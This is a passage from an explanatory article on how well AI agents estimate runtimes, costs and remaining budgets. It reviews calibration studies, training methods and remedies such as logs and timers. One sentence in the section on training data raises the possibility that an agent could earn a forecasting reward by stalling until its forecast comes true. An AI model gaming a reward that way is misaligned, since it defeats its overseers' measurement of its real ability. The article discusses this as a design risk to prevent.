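The Winkler score on the logarithms of runtimes, which penalises both wide ranges and misses, measures how much each improvement helps. If these logarithms follow a bell curve, the lowest average score for 90% ranges is about 4.13σ, where σ is the standard deviation that remains after the agent has used everything it knows about the job. Calibration training can lower the score to this minimum, but lowering it further requires more information about the job, which reduces σ.

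| Agent | Range | Share of repairs inside | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, no log | 8 to 15 minutes for every repair | 17% | 18.1 |
| Calibrated, no log | 1 to 120 minutes for every repair | 90% | 6.0 |
| Calibrated, with a log of similar repairs | 9 to 25 minutes for this kind of repair | 90% | 1.3 |

The last row assumes that the times for every kind of repair vary by the same proportion. Training lowers the score more than the log does, but only the log gives the user a range that helps them decide whether to wait.

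Real agents have more information than the one in this example, but the errors Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable 5.1 still imply a range of about 2 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes around a 15-minute forecast.

A single trial run can make a cost estimate much more accurate. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) made 2,700 runs of the open model Kimi K3 on five programming tasks, varying the task description and the reasoning setting, and then predicted the cost of each task under every combination. Predictions based only on the other four tasks had a median error of 161%. One trial run of the task itself, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten runs reduced it to 25%. The first trial run also raised the correlation between predicted and actual costs from 0.08 to 0.72.

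The other four tasks were almost no help in predicting the fifth, so a log has to contain similar jobs. A trial run requires doing the task once, so it makes sense mainly for jobs that recur. Smékal measured cost rather than time and used only one model. Some uncertainty remains after any number of trials, because repeated runs with identical settings typically varied by a factor of 1.34.

### Estimating the remaining budget

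Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can estimate how much more of a budget they need to finish a task. They first let an agent work without a limit and recorded how much each step used. They then showed the same model the record up to a given step, including the total used so far, and asked it to give a range for the amount still needed, or to answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within the budget. They did this for every step except the last, using only a sample of steps from the longest runs. Because the model made its estimates afterwards, they didn't add to the recorded usage.

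Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Search-R1 (questions that require several searches) and SWE-bench (software problems) had budgets in tokens. In the fourth task, Warehouse, the agent ran a simulated electronics distributor and had to reach a cash target within limits on spending, storage and simulated weeks. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true remaining amount in runs that could succeed.

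| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 23% | 30% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 21% | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36% | 21% | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11% | 0% | 7% | 17% |

On all four tasks, all five models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. Being good at a task did not guarantee good estimates: Opus 4.7 answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly, but Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges. In Warehouse, assuming that spending would continue at the same rate often predicted the remaining cost as well as the models did.

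The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping a run at the first "impossible" would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On SWE-bench, it would have saved 7% to 51% without stopping any successful run.

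### What training changed

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an easier version of Sokoban. They first trained it on example answers, each a range centred on the true number of tokens remaining, and then used reinforcement learning.

| Training | Correct on whether it could finish | Coverage of ranges | Median error of the range's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.5% | 66% |
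| Examples with ranges of ±30% | 91.1% | 37.4% | 54% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28% |
| Examples with ranges of ±1,000 tokens | 90.0% | 89.5% | 170% |

Half of the test positions were solvable, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The untrained model scored 25.5%, probably because many of its answers were in the wrong format. Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that the model already had the ability and needed to learn the format.

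High coverage can mean little when the ranges are wide. Those in the last row were up to 2,000 tokens wide on a puzzle with a budget of 2,500, much like the 1-to-120-minute range.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low coverage after reinforcement learning to a limit in the model's reasoning, but their reward may also have contributed. If the range [L, H] contains the true remaining number r, the reward is proportional to

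1 − (H − L)/r

and otherwise it is 0. Suppose r is equally likely to be any number from 500 to 1,500. The range with the highest average reward then runs from about 960 to 1,500 and contains r only 54% of the time. The full range, which always contains r, earns less than a third as much. A model that knew the probabilities perfectly would therefore still learn to give ranges that miss almost half the time. The prompts didn't name a confidence level either, so 47% can't be compared with a target such as 90%. A better test would ask for 90% ranges and train with the Winkler score.

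Coverage also varied with the task. After the same two stages of training on other tasks, Qwen2.5-7B reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% on Warehouse costs, but 0% on SWE-bench, where nearly half its answers were still in the wrong format. On a task they had not been trained on, Lin and colleagues' models earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the task they were trained on. An agent that has learned to estimate the resources needed for puzzles may therefore need new training to do the same for software repairs.

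### Why agents underestimate tokens but overestimate minutes

Agents underestimate how many tokens they will use but overestimate how many minutes they will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to estimate their token use on 500 SWE-bench problems, after inspecting the code but before starting the repair. All eight estimated too low, partly because their estimates were especially low for input tokens, the text a model reads. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39.

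Input tokens add up quickly because the harness sends the model the whole conversation again in every round. If each of n rounds adds c tokens, the model reads a total of

c × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 40 rounds of 2,000 tokens each, the conversation contains only 80,000 tokens, but the model reads 1.64 million. An agent that counts only the new text will be off by a factor of about 20. The effect on the runtime is much smaller, because services store text they have already processed and can reuse that work.

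This can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues did not count the re-read text and their models still underestimated. Agents may also not anticipate the failed attempts and repeated file views that Bai and colleagues found in the most expensive runs.

A time estimate depends on speed as well as token count. If an agent underestimates its token use by half and its speed by a factor of six, its time estimate will be three times too high. There is no evidence that agents calculate durations this way, though. They may instead start from human working times, which people write down far more often than token counts. Human judgements of difficulty are also a poor guide to an agent's token use. On 6.7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average problem rated at over an hour.

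The token and runtime studies also used different models and tasks. Researchers could separate the explanations by asking one agent to predict its token count, speed and runtime in minutes on the same jobs, then comparing all three predictions with the logged values.

### What training on time estimates would need

Training on time estimates requires records of how long tasks actually took. These are easy to collect for an agent's own runtime, because the harness can time every job. Such records are scarce for human work, so developers would have to rely on existing sources, such as software tickets with tracked hours.

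Calibration training also requires enough outcomes, because a single run is weak evidence about a probability. According to Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs differed by a factor of 30. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the outcomes available for training on forecasts of public events as sparse and delayed. By contrast, most agent runtimes are known within minutes or hours.

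The hardest requirement to meet is that conditions stay stable. Suppose an agent has learned that a certain kind of job takes 10 to 40 minutes, nearly all of it spent generating text. On a service 14 times as fast, the right range would be about 43 seconds to 3 minutes. One way around this is to train the agent to predict the number of tokens and tool calls, and have the harness convert them into minutes at the current speed. Training can also change how long the agent works, in which case outcomes from the previous version no longer describe the new one.

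Simpler calibration corrections have already failed on questions from a new source. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested several corrections on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market whose data had not been used to fit them. The traditional methods made calibration worse than no correction. The paper's own method, a small separate model that adjusts the forecasts, still improved calibration.

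Developers should also keep the forecasts out of the sessions where the agent does the work, or it could earn the reward by waiting until its forecast came true.

### Does the training carry over to ordinary prose?

Users usually see time estimates in the middle of a longer answer, without a confidence percentage. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two open models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each sentence of a long factual answer. The scores were better calibrated than those from methods that compare many sampled answers, and were about 20 times faster to produce. The improvement also held for subjects outside the training data.

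In the main version of the training, a second model checks every sentence against supporting evidence. This works for a date of birth, but no document records how long an unbuilt feature will take. Each sentence also gets only one score, which can hide a weak figure. For example, "The feature needs a new database table and will take two weeks" combines a claim someone can check in the code with an estimate that may have no basis.

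Most answers express confidence in words such as "probably". *MetaFaith* (2025) measures how well the wording matches the model's internal confidence:

F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds, from 0 to 1. Scores are averaged over all claims in the answer. If a model states a duration with a decisiveness of 0.9 but an internal confidence of 0.4, that claim scores 0.5.

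A model's use of "probably" could be informative even if it differs from people's, as long as the word always corresponds to the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's internal confidence in a claim as the share of other sampled answers that did not contradict it, then averaged this for each expression of uncertainty. These averages predicted internal confidence fairly well within one set of questions, but the error was larger across sets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different expressions were also close together, so a reader could not rely on "possibly" and "likely" to indicate different levels of confidence.

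Better wording can't fix a poor measure of confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites answers so that their wording matches a separately measured confidence level, and acknowledges that the quality of that measurement limits the result.

### Training on forecasts that later resolve

Forecasts of public events resemble time estimates because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles, including one about who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The training improved the model's forecasting accuracy and calibration. It also improved calibration on SimpleQA and two sets of exam-style questions, none of which involve forecasting.

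Rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration. With RLCR's reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a second point for a right answer reduced such answers to about 4% and improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score.

Other studies found gains from training on known outcomes. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model trained this way beat a much larger 235-billion-parameter model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a model learned to imitate a larger model's recorded forecasting runs, which lowered its Brier score on 230 new events by 19%. But it also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4, so some of the improvement may come from looking up more information rather than from better judgement of what it already knew.

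These results suggest that calibration can carry over between quite different kinds of question, which is more encouraging than BAGEN's results for budgets. But they don't show that it carries over to durations. Chandak and colleagues removed every question with a numerical answer from their training data, and they left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A time estimate in a project plan falls under both exclusions, because it is a number inside a long written forecast.

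### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it supplies | Where it helps most | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock or timer tool | A measurement of elapsed time | Reporting how long something took, keeping to a limit | How long the next job will take |
| Logged durations | Results of similar jobs | Forecasting recurring work | New kinds of job, changes of model or speed |
| Statistical correction | The size of past errors | Ranges that are generally too narrow | Which particular job is riskier |
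| Calibration training | Stated confidence that fits what the model knows | Questions with checkable answers | Information the model doesn't have |
| Declining to answer | No figure, but no false precision either | Cases without any record | The user's need to plan |

A timer, not calibration training, solves the problem for a run like Husk's. In AgentTime, a tool that returned the elapsed time made agents' retrospective estimates almost exact without training.

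A log is the most direct way to ground an agent's forecasts of its own work. *JOVE* (2026), a system that distributes parts of a task among several models, logs recent calls to each model, with their cost and duration, and gives more weight to calls that resemble the current task. If the log is empty, it uses default values. But records are often missing when people run new jobs or use different machines, as *Augur* (2026) points out for scientific computing.

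Statistical correction, such as the conformal method that Epstein and colleagues used, also needs a log. It is most useful when the model's forecasts already distinguish long jobs from short ones, because it keeps that information and corrects only the width of the forecast ranges. If the forecasts don't distinguish them, the harness would do about as well by reporting the range of times in the log.

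Calibration training is most useful where a model has relevant knowledge but states its confidence badly, such as when it judges whether its diagnosis of a bug is right. It can also help a model decide when to decline. Chandak and colleagues suggest substituting "I do not know" for any answer whose stated probability is below 10%. A blanket ban on time estimates, like Claude Code's former rule, would also suppress forecasts that a log supports.

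The remedies work best together. The agent could base a range on the durations in the log, and the harness could then widen that range according to past errors. If the log is empty, a calibrated agent can still give a broad range and say that the estimate is based only on the description of the job.
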